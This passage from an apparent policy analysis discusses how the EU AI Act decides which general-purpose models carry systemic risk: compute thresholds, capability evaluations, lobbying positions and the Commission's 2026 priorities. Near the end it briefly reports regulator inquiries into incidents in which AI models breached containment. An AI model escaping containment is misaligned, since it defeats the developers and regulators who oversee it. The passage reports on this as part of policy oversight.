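Independent evaluators could do some of the work, but if the provider chooses and pays them, they have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the rubber-stamping they say occurred in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular option because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

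Even a well-staffed regulator would depend partly on the companies' judgement. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and still partly define what "frontier" means. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. To classify models, the regulator would need to make at least some of them itself, because scores are comparable only if the tests followed the same rules.

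### What the parties want

Few people in this debate defend using compute alone, and even Heim and Koessler want it only as a first filter. Bommasani and colleagues say lawmakers should not rely solely on compute, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as a low-effort initial screen.

Their report for California's governor bases the choice of threshold on the purpose of the rule. Thresholds based on headcount or revenue can protect small companies, those based on evaluation results can target misuse, and those based on the number of users can target wide social effects. They advise against using headcount for frontier AI, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. They find evaluation results and observed impact promising, but they question which evaluations are trustworthy enough and note that the developer of an open model may not know how people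 use it. In the EU, their approach supports measuring capability, because that is what the Act sets out to regulate, and using compute as a practical aid.

Meyers and colleagues object to compute thresholds more strongly. They argue that a law should be technologically neutral, meaning it shouldn't favour one technical approach over another, and that a compute threshold treats models differently according to how developers built them. They also argue that it leads companies and officials to spend their effort counting operations instead of assessing risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

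Meyers and colleagues give distillation as an example. The Commission treats a distilled model as part of the original model's lifecycle if the original provider distils it, but not if another company does, even though the smaller model may inherit many of the same risks. A capability test would treat both cases alike.

As a simple alternative, they mention the number of users, which they consider neutral, easy to measure and hard to game. However, this number is unavailable before release, and Röttger and colleagues' work on reach shows that it is hard to count people who use a model through other companies' apps. It also doesn't measure the risk from a model that a few skilled attackers use. The number of users works better as a complement to a capability threshold than as a replacement for a compute threshold.

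Meyers and colleagues expect the compute threshold to matter less as the AI Office gains experience, because the number of relevant providers will probably stay manageable. This is plausible for the dozen or so companies known to have trained models above 10^25 FLOP. It is less certain for developers below that level, because there are more of them and the Office has less reason to examine them.

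Microsoft Deutschland (2025), in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, calls capability evaluations the best way to assess generality and capability. It accepts compute as an "imperfect proxy" for now, because benchmarks saturate, change often and lack a standard method. It therefore asks for a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and for a capability-based approach as an "optional alternative". The company sent this submission to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, and the German parliament's Lobbyregister lists it in *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025).

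If a rule allows a choice between compute and capability measures, its effect depends on who chooses. If the regulator can use either measure, more models enter the class. If the provider can choose, it will pick whichever measure keeps its model out, so only models that exceed both thresholds remain. In the invented example, letting the provider choose would reduce the number of high-impact models caught from 8 under compute alone to 5.6.

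Microsoft also wanted easier terms for modified versions of models that had already gone through the safety process. A draft of the EU's code of practice, which helps providers comply with the Act, would have exempted these versions from repeating that process if, among other conditions, they scored no higher than the original on general benchmarks. Microsoft proposed applying this benchmark condition to only a majority of relevant categories, and suggested six categories. A modified model could then meet the condition even if it improved at autonomous work and software engineering, as long as it stayed level in the other four. The draft's other conditions, such as the absence of new risks, might still rule out an exemption.

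### Where the EU stands in December 2026

The Commission seems to have given the compute threshold priority over the capability route. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note from February that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but work on the criteria for systemic risk was on a "de-prioritised" list. It was unclear whether the Commission would adopt anything on those criteria in 2026. The top priority was an act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

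Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

In June the Commission appointed the scientific panel, which can issue qualified alerts and could provide evidence about capability. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met on 23 November to discuss the scope of its first work on evaluations and on risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. It had already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models breached containment. Those requests concern the safety practices of well-known developers, which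 is a different task from finding capable models that nobody has classified.

Pressure for independent checks is also growing. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and evaluation results. They argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on what providers declare about themselves.

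The AI Office plans to hold an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside experts work with employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what qualifications these evaluators need, who should grade them, what they may see and when a company may delay or redact their findings. The workshop concerns models already in the strictest class, but the answers could also help the Office decide whose test results to trust when it classifies a model.
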